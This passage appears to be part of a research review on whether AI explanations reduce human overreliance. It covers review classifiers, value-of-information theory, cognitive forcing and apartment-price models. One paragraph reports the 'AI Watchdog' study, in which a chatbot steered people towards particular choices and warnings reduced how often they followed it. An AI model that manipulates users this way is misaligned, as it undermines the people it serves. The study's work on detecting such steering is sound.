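A reader who sees only the first highlight learns that the review contains praise, but many negative reviews do too. Suppose 95% of positive reviews and 60% of negative ones contain a sentence worth highlighting as praise, and half of all reviews are positive. Seeing such a sentence then raises the chance that a review is positive only from 50% to 61%. By contrast, a sentence in a trustworthy biography that gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace would raise the chance that "Ulm" is right to nearly 100%.

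The second highlight shows the reader that the review also contains a complaint, but not whether the complaint outweighs the praise. Bansal and colleagues think it helps because people might otherwise stop at the opening praise and miss the ending. This fits their pilot study, where two-sided highlights led to less overreliance than one-sided ones. But if the highlight works by prompting people to keep reading, they still have to judge the review themselves.

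The reviews were short, and the researchers chose only unambiguous ones, so anyone who read a whole review could tell what it meant. People took about 17 seconds per review. Even if a highlight were enough to determine the answer, it could save only a few seconds, so the cost-benefit framework from the maze experiments also predicts little effect here.

### Fake hotel reviews

People find fake reviews much harder to judge. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half from the travel site TripAdvisor and half invented by paid writers. They trained a simple classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, on 80% of the reviews. It correctly classified 87% of the remaining 320.

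Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 of those 320 reviews after practising on three. One explanation shaded the ten words with the largest weights, without showing whether each counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive". Another added the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive one.

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Classifier's label | 61.9% |
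| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and shaded words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Classifier alone | 87.0% |

Without help, people did no better than chance. Those who saw explanations were much more accurate than those who saw only the label, but accepting every label would have given 87% accuracy. Telling people how accurate the classifier was improved their scores slightly more than either explanation did.

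Readers can't tell from the shaded words whether a review is fake. One reviewer complained of congealed eggs at breakfast and a gym without towels. The classifier labelled the review deceptive, but a disappointed guest or a paid writer could have mentioned either detail. Lai and Tan point out that someone could copy a genuine review and post it as their own, which would make the same words deceptive. No reader could tell from the text which copy was genuine, just as no lender could tell Fok and Weld's two identical loan applications apart.

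Explanations did teach people a little about fake reviews in general. Participants who saw the shaded words without a label did slightly but significantly better than people with no help. One participant noticed that "my" was shaded many times in a deceptive practice review, then looked for the same pattern in reviews whose truth they could not check.

### The score of an ideal reasoner

Guo, Ustun and Hullman presented a framework at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 for measuring how much a piece of information could improve decisions before anyone tests it on people. The framework starts from a decision problem with four parts: the possible states of the world, the actions open to the person, a score for each pairing of action and state, and how likely each state is before the person sees the information. For a hotel review, the states are "genuine" and "deceptive",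 the actions are to leave the review alone or flag it, and the score is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one.

Whatever the person sees before acting is a signal. Writing $V$ for the signal, $a$ for the action, $s$ for the state and $u$ for the score, the ideal reasoner's average score is

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid V = v\big]\Big].$$

With no signal, the ideal reasoner takes the same best action every time and scores $R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$. A signal's value of information is $R_V - R_\varnothing$.

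*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without one, 50 for carrying one on a dry day, and none otherwise. If 40% of days are cloudy, and it rains on 60% of cloudy days and 10% of clear ones, it rains on 30% of days overall.

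A person who doesn't look at the sky loses 30 points a day on average by leaving the umbrella at home and 35 by carrying it, so their best average score is $R_\varnothing = -30$. A person who looks should carry the umbrella on cloudy days, losing 20 points on average, and leave it at home on clear days, losing 10. Their average score is $0.4 \times (-20) + 0.6 \times (-10) = -14$, so looking at the sky raises the average score by 16 points.

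### Why the explanation adds nothing for that reasoner

Someone who has already seen the clouds gains nothing from a friend who looked at the same sky and reports that it is cloudy. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's theorem, the first proposition in their paper, makes the same point about an explanation $Z$ that a program computes from the case information $X$ and the model's prediction. Guo and colleagues prove it with a result that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953, but there is also a short direct argument:

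1. The program always produces the same explanation from the same case and prediction. An ideal reasoner who has both could work out the explanation in advance.
2. Seeing the explanation therefore rules out no possibility that was still open, and each state of the world stays exactly as likely as before.
3. With the same probabilities, every action has the same expected score as before, so the best action and its score are also unchanged.
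4. This holds for every case, so it holds for the average over all cases, which is $R$.

The argument also covers highlights placed at random. Their positions are not a fixed function of the text, but they depend only on chance, so they give no information about whether a review is fake, and step 2 still holds.

Neither the model's prediction nor its confidence score adds information for an ideal reasoner who has everything the model received. People judging the beer reviews did better when they saw both, even though the model derived both from text they could read. So the proposition can't be used to judge what is useful to people. Hullman suspects that results like the proposition have led some authors to call such explanations useless.

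The proposition also assumes that the ideal reasoner knows a great deal, including how often every word appears in fake reviews, so the highlights are redundant for that reasoner. The participant who learned to look for "my" did not know beforehand that fake reviews use the word often. The classifier had learned this from 1,280 labelled reviews, and the highlights conveyed some of what it had learned. A person can therefore learn something about fake reviews in general from a highlight, even though it adds nothing about the particular review.

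Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect reasoner whom an explanation could help. One sees the evidence imprecisely and may find it easier to draw conclusions from the explanation than from the full case. The other has the right beliefs but doesn't always pick the best action, and may use the explanation to estimate whether the prediction is correct. Both need some prior knowledge. Someone who knew nothing about fake reviews or the classifier would have no basis for judging a highlighted word, and would benefit only if the explanation contained direct information about the truth, such as the probability that the label is right.

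### Four ways to value an explanation

Guo and colleagues first define a ceiling, $R_X - R_\varnothing$, the most that the information in the case could add to anyone's score. They call it the theoretic value of explanation, although it is the same for every explanation of a given task. If it is small, no explanation computed from the case can help much. They then define four more quantities, using $A$ for the decisions people make without the explanation and $B$ for people's actual average score.

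| Value | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $R_Z - R_\varnothing$ | What an ideal reasoner gains from the explanation alone, without the case |
| Contextual | $R_X - R_Z$ | What the case would still add for an ideal reasoner who has the explanation |
| Human-complementary | $R_X - R_A$ | What the case holds beyond the information already present in people's decisions |
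| Behavioural | $B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$ | What people actually gain when they see the explanation |

The independent and contextual values add up to the ceiling. Guo and colleagues divide the human-complementary value in the same way, into a part the explanation supplies by itself, $R_{A \cup Z} - R_A$, and a part that remains in the case.

An explanation with a low independent value can still be useful. Guo, Hartline and colleagues illustrate this with two random bits, where the state is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Either bit alone gives no information about the state, but the two together determine it. An explanation could likewise add a lot of information to the case even if it carries none on its own.

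$R_A$ measures how informative people's decisions are, which can differ from how accurate they are. If someone is wrong about 90% of hotel reviews, an ideal reasoner who sees only those decisions would reverse them all and be right 90% of the time. People who notice the relevant evidence but draw the wrong conclusion from it can therefore perform poorly and still have a high $R_A$.

Guo and colleagues recommend checking the theoretic and human-complementary values before running an experiment with explanations. The first check needs only labelled cases, and the second needs a small group of people who decide without explanations. If either value is small, the explanation can add little.

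### The two review studies again

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to the data from both studies of reviews. For fake hotel reviews, the shaded words and the similar reviews each carried 40 to 50% of the theoretic value on their own. Relative to what people's own decisions already contained, the two explanations supplied about 26 to 39% of the human-complementary value. Decisions people made with only the label carried about a fifth of the available information, so there was much left to gain.

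The behavioural values were also large. Compared with showing the label alone, shading words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), showing similar reviews by 8 (4 to 11) and shading random words by 7 (3 to 10).

For both positive and negative reviews, highlights carried some information on their own but almost none that people's decisions did not already contain. The behavioural values were correspondingly close to zero, ranging from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1 across the four kinds of explanation and two kinds of review. Guo and colleagues write that the framework would have predicted this failure if applied before the experiment.

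That is a reasonable use of the measures, but Guo and colleagues made the prediction after seeing the result, and the estimates behind it are rough. No two reviews are identical, so an ideal reasoner who learned from the data would match each review to its label and appear to score perfectly. To avoid this, they group similar reviews into clusters and treat each cluster as one signal. The computed values depend on how they draw the clusters, and Bansal and colleagues used only 50 reviews for each kind of product. The published data from the hotel study did not include the explanations participants saw, so Guo and colleagues regenerated them with the original method, which for random shading meant drawing new random words.

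Fok and Weld's simpler account, that explanations make people defer, also fits both studies. On the hotel reviews, deferring helped because people were guessing and the classifier was right 87% of the time. On the beer and book reviews, people were about as accurate as the system, so accepting more of its answers gained little. The random shading helps show which account is right.

### Highlights chosen at random

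In Lai and Tan's study, people followed the classifier's label 78.7% of the time when they saw the real shading and 73.4% of the time when they saw random shading. Both groups followed it more often than people who saw only the label. Because the real shading had a significantly larger effect, Lai and Tan concluded that people could interpret something valuable in it.

In the published figures, people shown real shading followed 78.7% of labels from a classifier that was right 87% of the time, and their own accuracy was 72.5%. They must therefore have accepted about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones. The same calculation for random shading, using the accuracy of about 69% that the reanalysis implies, gives about three quarters of the right labels and two thirds of the wrong ones. Real shading made people accept more of both kinds but did not make them better at telling the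 two apart. The gap between the two acceptance rates was, if anything, slightly smaller than with random shading.

People accepted about five more labels in every hundred with real shading than with random shading. Because most labels were right, this could account for the extra three points from real shading even if people read nothing useful in the words. Perhaps words such as "my" look more like a reason than arbitrary words do.

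Lai and Tan saw the same readiness to accept the classifier's predictions in another test, where they gave people false figures for its accuracy. People told that it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, still followed it more often than people told nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when the statement added that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10.

Any account of why explanations help has to explain the seven-point gain from randomly shaded words. Random words can't help people verify an answer, but Fok and Weld can attribute the gain to deference. They also limit their claim to complementary performance, which no group reached on this task, since the best one scored more than 12 points below the classifier.

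The information account explains the gain from random shading less well. By the first proposition, random shading gives an ideal reasoner nothing beyond the review, so any benefit must come from helping people extract more from the text. But random shading can pick out the revealing words only by luck, and people gained by making more use of the label, which they already had. The behavioural value does not show where a gain comes from, so a large value can mean either that people learned something or that they deferred to the label.

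A mental-effort account would have to explain why arbitrary shading made people think harder and yet follow the classifier more often. An account based on predicting the model's behaviour doesn't obviously explain why highlighting words unrelated to the model would help. For all of these accounts, a gain on a task where the AI system is far ahead of people is weak evidence unless the experiment also includes a meaningless explanation. Bansal and colleagues' experiment is more informative because people and the system were equally good, so persuasion alone could not raise scores by much.

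### The objection to verifiability

Guo and colleagues also use the information account to object to Fok and Weld, arguing that verifiability matches usefulness only where the explanation itself reveals the truth. A signal that doesn't reveal the answer by itself can still improve decisions if it helps people make better use of what they know. For example, a warning that a model is unreliable contains no information about a particular case, but it may lead a doctor to trust their own examination.

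The maze experiments are a good test of whether a verifiable explanation has to reveal the truth by itself to be useful. A worker had to choose among four exits, and the system was right 80% of the time. If the right exit scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, guessing gives $R_\varnothing = 0.25$ and the system's answer alone gives 0.80. The maze itself gives $R_X = 1$, because an ideal reasoner can solve it. A route shown without the walls does little more than name an exit, so its independent value is about $0.80 - 0.25 = 0.55$. The remaining 0.20 comes from the maze.

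An ideal reasoner scores 1 on the maze with or without the route, yet people who saw a route drawn on a large maze accepted far fewer wrong answers. The route does not reveal the truth by itself, since a reader has to compare it with the walls. Taken literally, then, Guo and colleagues' condition fails in the clearest case of a useful explanation. They could reply that the route and the walls together reveal the truth, but the walls alone already do, and the route changes only how much work the reader must do.

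The written routes are a harder case for the information account, because every value that Guo and colleagues compute for an ideal reasoner is the same for the written and drawn versions. Only the behavioural value reflects how much better people did with the drawn version, and that value is the experimental result itself. To predict that result, the account needs a measure of how much effort each signal takes to use. Guo and colleagues mention effort when they describe an imperfect reasoner who finds it easier to work from the explanation than from the case. This is close to Fok and Weld's claim that a good explanation makes checking easier.

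Guo and colleagues have a stronger case with signals that don't show by themselves whether an answer is right. Suppose an AI system reads lung scans and highlights the region that influenced it most. On half of the scans the highlight falls inside the lung, and the system is right on 95% of them. On the other half it falls outside, and the system is right on only 60%. A doctor who is right 80% of the time on both kinds, and who knows this pattern, could accept the system's answer when the highlight is inside the lung and decide alone otherwise. The doctor would then be right on 87.5% of scans, compared with 80% for the doctor alone and 77.5% for the system. This is complementary performance, achieved without verifying any of the system's diagnoses.

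Fok and Weld accept that such cases exist but think they are rare. They could add that the doctor would have got the same warning more directly from a well-calibrated confidence score, as people apparently did with the beer reviews. On that view, this kind of explanation is useful only if it signals unreliability better than the confidence score does, and neither study of reviews found one that did.

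The disagreement also depends on what counts as an explanation. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often leave measures of uncertainty out of explainable AI. Bansal and colleagues found that confidence scores produced complementary performance on three tasks without letting anyone verify an answer. This disproves Fok and Weld's claim as a general statement only if a confidence score is an explanation. Fok and Weld treat confidence as the baseline that an explanation has to beat, and they do not appear to have published a reply to the objection.

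## Meal choices, and making people think first

People who followed a classifier more often because random words were shaded can hardly have been thinking about what those words meant. On one account, people don't think through most explanations, so a better explanation changes little until something makes them think.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) bases this account on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, habitual judgement from slow, deliberate reasoning. Deliberate reasoning takes effort, so people use it sparingly. They form a general impression of how competent the AI system is and use that to decide whether to follow its recommendations, instead of evaluating each one. People may then treat an explanation only as a sign of competence, whatever its content.

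Their remedy, cognitive forcing, comes from medicine. It adds a step at the moment of decision to interrupt habitual judgement. A hospital might give doctors a checklist, make them pause before settling on a diagnosis, or ask them to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that such steps improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases does.

### Replacing the rice

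Participants in their experiment saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that was similar in flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten, so someone guessing would pick the right ingredient to replace about one time in ten.

A simulated AI system picked the right ingredient to remove on 75% of the questions. On the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the ingredient with the next highest amount, which was always low in carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, each with an estimated carbohydrate reduction and a score for how similar it would taste.

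The researchers built three forcing designs. In one, people decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. A sixth condition had no AI.

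Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people online and analysed the answers of 199. They excluded the others mainly because 49 people had repeatedly chosen to remove ingredients that were not on the plate. Most people answered 12 scored questions with each of two designs, and the system was wrong on three of each 12. The table shows how often people found the main source of carbohydrates. The last row is calculated from the first two because the paper does not report how often people accepted right suggestions.

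| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found it when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. The share of people who chose some other wrong ingredient hardly changed, so those who stopped following the AI mostly found the right one. People in the forcing conditions still did much worse on these questions than people with no AI.

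Overall accuracy barely changed. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong, but seems to have lowered it by about five points on the three quarters the AI got right, which cancels most of the gain. The five-point loss is an estimate and could be due to chance. Neither group came near the AI's own accuracy of 75%.

The benefit was also smaller on the full task. When the AI was wrong, people chose both the right ingredient to remove and its best replacement 9% of the time with forcing, 3% with ordinary designs and 18% with no AI. Overreliance fell from 30% to 26% on this stricter measure, but the difference was not significant.

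On the first choice, though, forcing seems to have improved people's judgement as well as making them more cautious. With ordinary designs, they accepted about 72% of right suggestions and 64% of wrong ones. With forcing, they accepted about 67% and 48%, so the gap grew from 8 points to 19.

Fok and Weld could explain this gain too, because people could check the suggestion. If the photograph showed chicken, broccoli and rice but the system's list left out the rice, anyone who compared the two could see the mistake. The ordinary designs allowed the same check, but few people made it, which is the best evidence here for the engagement account.

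But the experiment can't show that people read the explanation more carefully, because no reported condition combined forcing with a suggestion that had no explanation. People may have just studied the plate for longer. The researchers also didn't measure thinking directly, and people rated the task almost equally difficult with ordinary and forcing designs, at 2.86 and 2.84 out of 5. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the study doesn't show which kind of interruption works best.

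### A liking for effort

If forcing works by making people think, it might be most helpful to people who like thinking. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants into a high and a low half.

Across all the designs with AI, the high half found the source of the carbohydrates 67% of the time and the low half 44%. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised that rate from 8% to 29% for the high half and from 9% to 26% for the low half. On the full task, the high half improved from 2% to 11%, while the low half's change from 3% to 6% was not significant.

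The researchers conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who already enjoy effortful thought and could widen the gap between them and people who don't. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because they tested each half of the participants separately and report no test of whether the benefit differed between the halves. On the simpler choice, the gains were nearly equal.

The high half, who gained most on the full task, trusted the AI less with forcing than with ordinary designs and were less keen to use it often. The low half's ratings did not change significantly. The Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a commentator who expects professionals in medicine or law to put up with such friction, but expects users of consumer products to abandon it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only on the few decisions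 where it is likely to change the result.

### What people learn from an explanation alone

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) used learning to test whether people had thought about an explanation, because people who think about an explanation should remember something from it. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions. The first measured what participants already knew, the second came with help, and a later one measured what they had learned.

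The researchers scored gains as a share of the possible improvement, so someone who went from 50% right to 75% scored 0.5. They ran three experiments with different kinds of AI help. Each experiment also included some questions where people learned only whether they were right, and others where they then read a short explanation as well.

| AI help | Gain with the help on screen | Gain on the later question | Later gain after "right" or "wrong" only | Later gain after an explanation as feedback |
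|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own decision first, then both (268 people) | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation (221 people) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of help improved people's immediate answers, but people learned from the AI only when it gave an explanation without a recommendation. The pattern held in a replication with new participants. Gajos and Mamykina think people given a recommendation can act on it without using the explanation, while people given only an explanation must work out what it implies.

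The result for deciding first is hard to reconcile with the engagement account, because deciding first was one of the forcing designs in the carbohydrate experiment. If it had made people think about the explanation, they should have learned from it. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that it may instead make people reflect on their own knowledge and stand by their own judgement. That could reduce overreliance even if nobody read the explanation closely.

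The experiments don't show whether explanations on their own help people catch errors, because the simulated AI was always right. People who see no recommendation can't accept a wrong one, but they could still trust a false statement about avocados. The screen layout may also have affected the results, because green arrows pointed at the explanation when it appeared alone and at the recommended meal otherwise.

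### More cautious, or better at judging

The engagement account predicts that extra effort will improve decisions even when nothing on the screen can confirm the answer. Fok and Weld's argument implies that, without a way to check the answer, extra effort will change how often people accept advice but not how well they tell good advice from bad. Comparing the two predictions requires acceptance rates for both good and bad advice, but many experiments report only the rate for bad advice.

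Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, report both. They gave 400 people two hard five-option LSAT questions and two photographs of jars, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in each jar. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers showed good and bad advice equally often.

One group saw the model's answer and reasoning. Another also saw a reminder to verify the information, and a third saw the words with the lowest model confidence highlighted in red or pink. The fourth group saw reasoning for an LSAT answer without the answer itself, or reasoning that stopped one step before the final estimate for a jar.

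The table covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, good advice means advice closer to the truth than the person's own estimate, and any movement towards the advice counts as accepting it.

| Task | Advice | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | Answer and reasoning | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| LSAT | Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
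| LSAT | Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Jars | Estimate and reasoning | 91% | 85% | 6 points |
| Jars | Final step left out | 67% | 57% | 10 points |

Highlighting uncertain words on the LSAT reduced acceptance of bad advice by 18 points, but it also reduced acceptance of good advice, so the gap between the two rates hardly changed. The same happened on the jar task when people had to finish the calculation. Bo and colleagues used the ratio of the two rates to measure how well people told good advice from bad, and neither change in the ratio was significant. Half of the advice in this experiment was bad, which makes caution look better. If the advice were good in 80% of disagreements, highlighting would make people reject about 11 more pieces of good advice in every 100 disagreements and avoid fewer than four bad ones.

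The reminder to verify did better. On the LSAT, it reduced acceptance of bad advice without reducing acceptance of good advice, and its ratio was the only one that improved significantly ($p = 0.04$). It had no such effect on the jar task. This fits Fok and Weld's claim, because a reader can test an argument against the question but can't count beans hidden behind other beans. But the researchers did not test whether the effect differed between the two tasks, and a single significant result among many comparisons could be due to chance.

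Spending more time on the advice did not improve people's judgement. People who saw the reminder spent about as long on the advice as the comparison group, while those who had to finish the jar calculation took nearly twice as long relative to their first attempt. These results do not show whether deciding before seeing the advice helps, because every group did that. The comparison group may therefore have been more careful than people who see advice immediately.

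### Plans, emergencies and warnings

Newer AI systems often show a plan before they carry out a task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on such plans. They asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked to proceed.

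The paper's abstract calls the question about assumptions the most effective at reducing overreliance. People who answered it accepted significantly fewer faulty plans than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from people who were asked no question.

A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy instead of the highest, with odds of an accurate judgement 0.45 times those of people with no question ($p = 0.002$). Accuracy is also higher on the plans with errors, while in the raw figures it is lower. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had predicted inaccurate judgements by mistake. If so, the question about assumptions did help. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

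The assumption question may have given people something to check, as well as making them think. For each step, GPT-4o wrote an assumption and a false alternative for people to choose between. They could compare the assumption with the source material, whereas the what-if question gave them only a scenario to imagine. In a separate interview study, one person used the assumption question to spot that a plan relied on information the source did not contain.

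Forcing has also failed outright. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment, published by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into 373 people's decisions about psychiatric violence risk, particularly among people low in need for cognition. In an earlier experiment on this kind of decision, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants read summaries of crisis-line calls and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were to call the police only if they thought the man described might turn violent. A call summary can't confirm such a prediction, so Fok and Weld would expect forcing to do little good. But Vejandla and colleagues measured bias, which is different from failing to notice a wrong answer.

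*AI Watchdog* also tested making people think, in conversations where a chatbot tried to steer them towards particular choices. People followed 71.7% of the steered advice without any warning and 53.7% when a separate program warned them as it happened. When they also had to reply to each warning in writing, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. With only 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It measured only steered advice, so it can't show whether the warnings improved people's judgement or just made them warier.

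### Whether cheap checking makes people think

Partial explanations allow a more direct comparison of the two accounts. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested them as a form of forcing, since a reader has to work out the missing part. They asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance, but less than complete ones did. If the benefit came mainly from effort, the partial explanations should have worked better, just as the written maze routes should have worked better than the drawn ones.

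The cost-benefit framework from the maze experiments could reconcile the accounts. On this view, an explanation that is easy to check is itself what makes people think. Forcing, like the 50-cent bonuses in the maze study, changes the balance in another way. Someone who has to decide first has already spent the effort of solving the problem, so the solving cost drops out of the maze inequality, and checking pays when

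$$(1-a)hV > c_v.$$

With the earlier invented figures, checking would now be worthwhile if it cost less than 8.35 cents, up from 4.35. But the person spends 20 cents' worth of effort on every maze, including the many where the AI system is right. If the explanation offers no shortcut and checking takes as much effort as solving, checking still isn't worthwhile, and the person has two answers with no good way to choose between them.

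Bo and colleagues use the same framework to explain why people ignored good advice about the jars when they had to finish the calculation. Getting the advice may have seemed to take more effort than it was worth.

The weak point of this view is that people often skip easy checks. In the carbohydrate experiment, comparing a short list with a photograph took little effort, yet only 8% of people with ordinary designs found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. A reminder to verify seems to have helped on the LSAT, though it doesn't make checking any easier. Defenders of the framework can answer that noticing there is something to check also takes effort, but that is another kind of effort the maze study didn't measure.

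Fake hotel reviews would make a better test, because people judging them alone did no better than chance and the text gives them little to check. If thinking harder is what matters, making people decide first should help them tell the classifier's right labels from its wrong ones. If they need a way to check the answer, deciding first should make them reject more labels, whether right or wrong.

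## Apartment prices, and being able to predict the model

Someone who works with a fake-review classifier long enough might stop checking its labels one by one and learn its habits instead. They might notice that it calls a review deceptive whenever "my" comes up often. Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output, right or wrong. On the simulatability account, a good explanation teaches people the model's habits, and people who can predict a model will know when to distrust it.

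The argument is that an explanation shows which features of a case move the model's output, so a person who understands it can predict the output for a new case. If that person also knows something about the subject, which the explanation does not teach, they can foresee where the output will be wrong and override it there.

### Bathrooms at $350,000 each

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested the argument in four experiments with 3,800 online participants. With a model's help, participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. They saw eight features of each apartment, including the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor area and the distance from the subway.

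The simplest model used only two of the eight. The instructions to participants, which a 2018 draft of the paper reproduces, explain it as a sum:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000.$$

A longer model kept these terms and added one for each of the other six features. The researchers chose the ordinary apartments so that both models priced them the same to the nearest $100,000, and the groups differed only in how the model looked on screen. Some people saw the formula, others saw a black box that showed the input features and the predicted price, and one group had no model.

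The first experiment had 1,250 people, about 250 in each group. They practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. Then, for each test apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The table shows the average gaps for the ten ordinary test apartments.

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between own estimate and model's price | Gap between own estimate and true price |
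|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Formula, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The short formula made the model much easier to predict ($p < 0.001$), but the long formula made it harder to predict than no formula. People who saw the short formula also said they were more confident in the model than people with the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow it any more closely. Following it would have helped, because the model alone missed the true price by roughly $170,000 on average, based on the published prices, which was less than any group did.

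The last two test apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and two bathrooms, and had sold for $649,000. The short formula predicted a price of $1.19 million. People with no model estimated its price more accurately than people with a model, and people who saw a formula did worse than people who saw a black box ($p < 0.001$).

The researchers invented the other apartment, which squeezed one bedroom and three bathrooms into 726 square feet. The formula gives

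$$3 \times 350{,}000 + 726{,}000 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000,$$

and $700,000 of that comes from the two extra bathrooms. People with the short formula valued this apartment at $1.48 million on average, almost the same as the $1.5 million on their screens. The other three groups averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million. An invented apartment has no true price, but it is hard to believe that those bathrooms would nearly double its value.

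The people who could best predict the model were therefore the ones who corrected it least, although they had the information they needed to see the mistake, since the formula has no term for bedrooms and the screen showed only one bedroom. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave the same result. People with the short formula valued the invented apartment at $146,000, while the model predicted $150,000.

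### Why the formula did not expose the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. People could still see their guess of the model's price while they made their own estimate, and those who predicted the model well had guessed a price that was too high for the apartment. The formula may also have crowded the screen, so that people overlooked the apartment's odd layout.

In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model. The formula no longer made people worse at correcting the odd apartments. Estimating first, which was also one of the forcing designs in the meal experiments, probably made them look at each apartment carefully. On ordinary apartments, people moved 64% of the way from their first estimate to the model's price when they saw a formula, and 55% when they saw the two-feature black box. But in the first experiment, people's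 estimates were slightly further from the model's when they saw a formula, so the formula's effect on ordinary apartments is unclear.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, dropped the step where people guessed the model's price. People who saw the formula still corrected the model's prices for the odd apartments less than people who saw the black box ($p < 0.001$ for each apartment), so making a high guess first can't be the whole explanation. Half of the participants saw a message in red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led people to move further from the model's price, and with it, seeing the formula no longer made people correct the model less.

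This fits the idea that people with the formula could predict the model but didn't distrust it because they failed to notice the layout. But the warning also asked people to take the layout into account. It appeared only on apartments the model had overpriced, so the experiment can't show whether people would abandon a good price just as quickly after a false alarm. All four experiments used laypeople and a very simple kind of model, and their evidence about large mistakes comes from three unusual apartments, two of them invented.

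### Knowing the output and knowing the answer

Researchers had already begun to measure which explanations help people predict a model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two tests. In forward simulation, people study examples of a model's behaviour and then predict its output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict its output for an altered version of that input.

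Their 32 students predicted the outputs of two models, making each prediction before and after seeing explanations. One model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers made sure that each model was wrong on half of the cases. If the models had usually been right, students could have scored well just by giving the right answer themselves.

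Before they saw explanations, students predicted the review model correctly 63% of the time and the income model 71%, where guessing would give 50%. Of five kinds of explanation, only two produced a clear gain:

- LIME, which approximates the model near one input by a weighted sum of a few features, improved predictions of the income model by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20).
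- Showing the known case that the model treated as most similar improved predictions for altered inputs by about 10 points (1 to 18).

Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one significant result on average. Students' ratings of an explanation also did not predict whether it had helped them.

One of their reviews shows that a student can predict the model's label without judging whether it is correct. The model labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights that outweighed the negative weight on "sucks". A student who saw this could work out that the model would still label the review positive if someone replaced "sucks" with "bothers", and it did. After seeing LIME or the similar case, students got five of six predictions right on this item, up from three of six.

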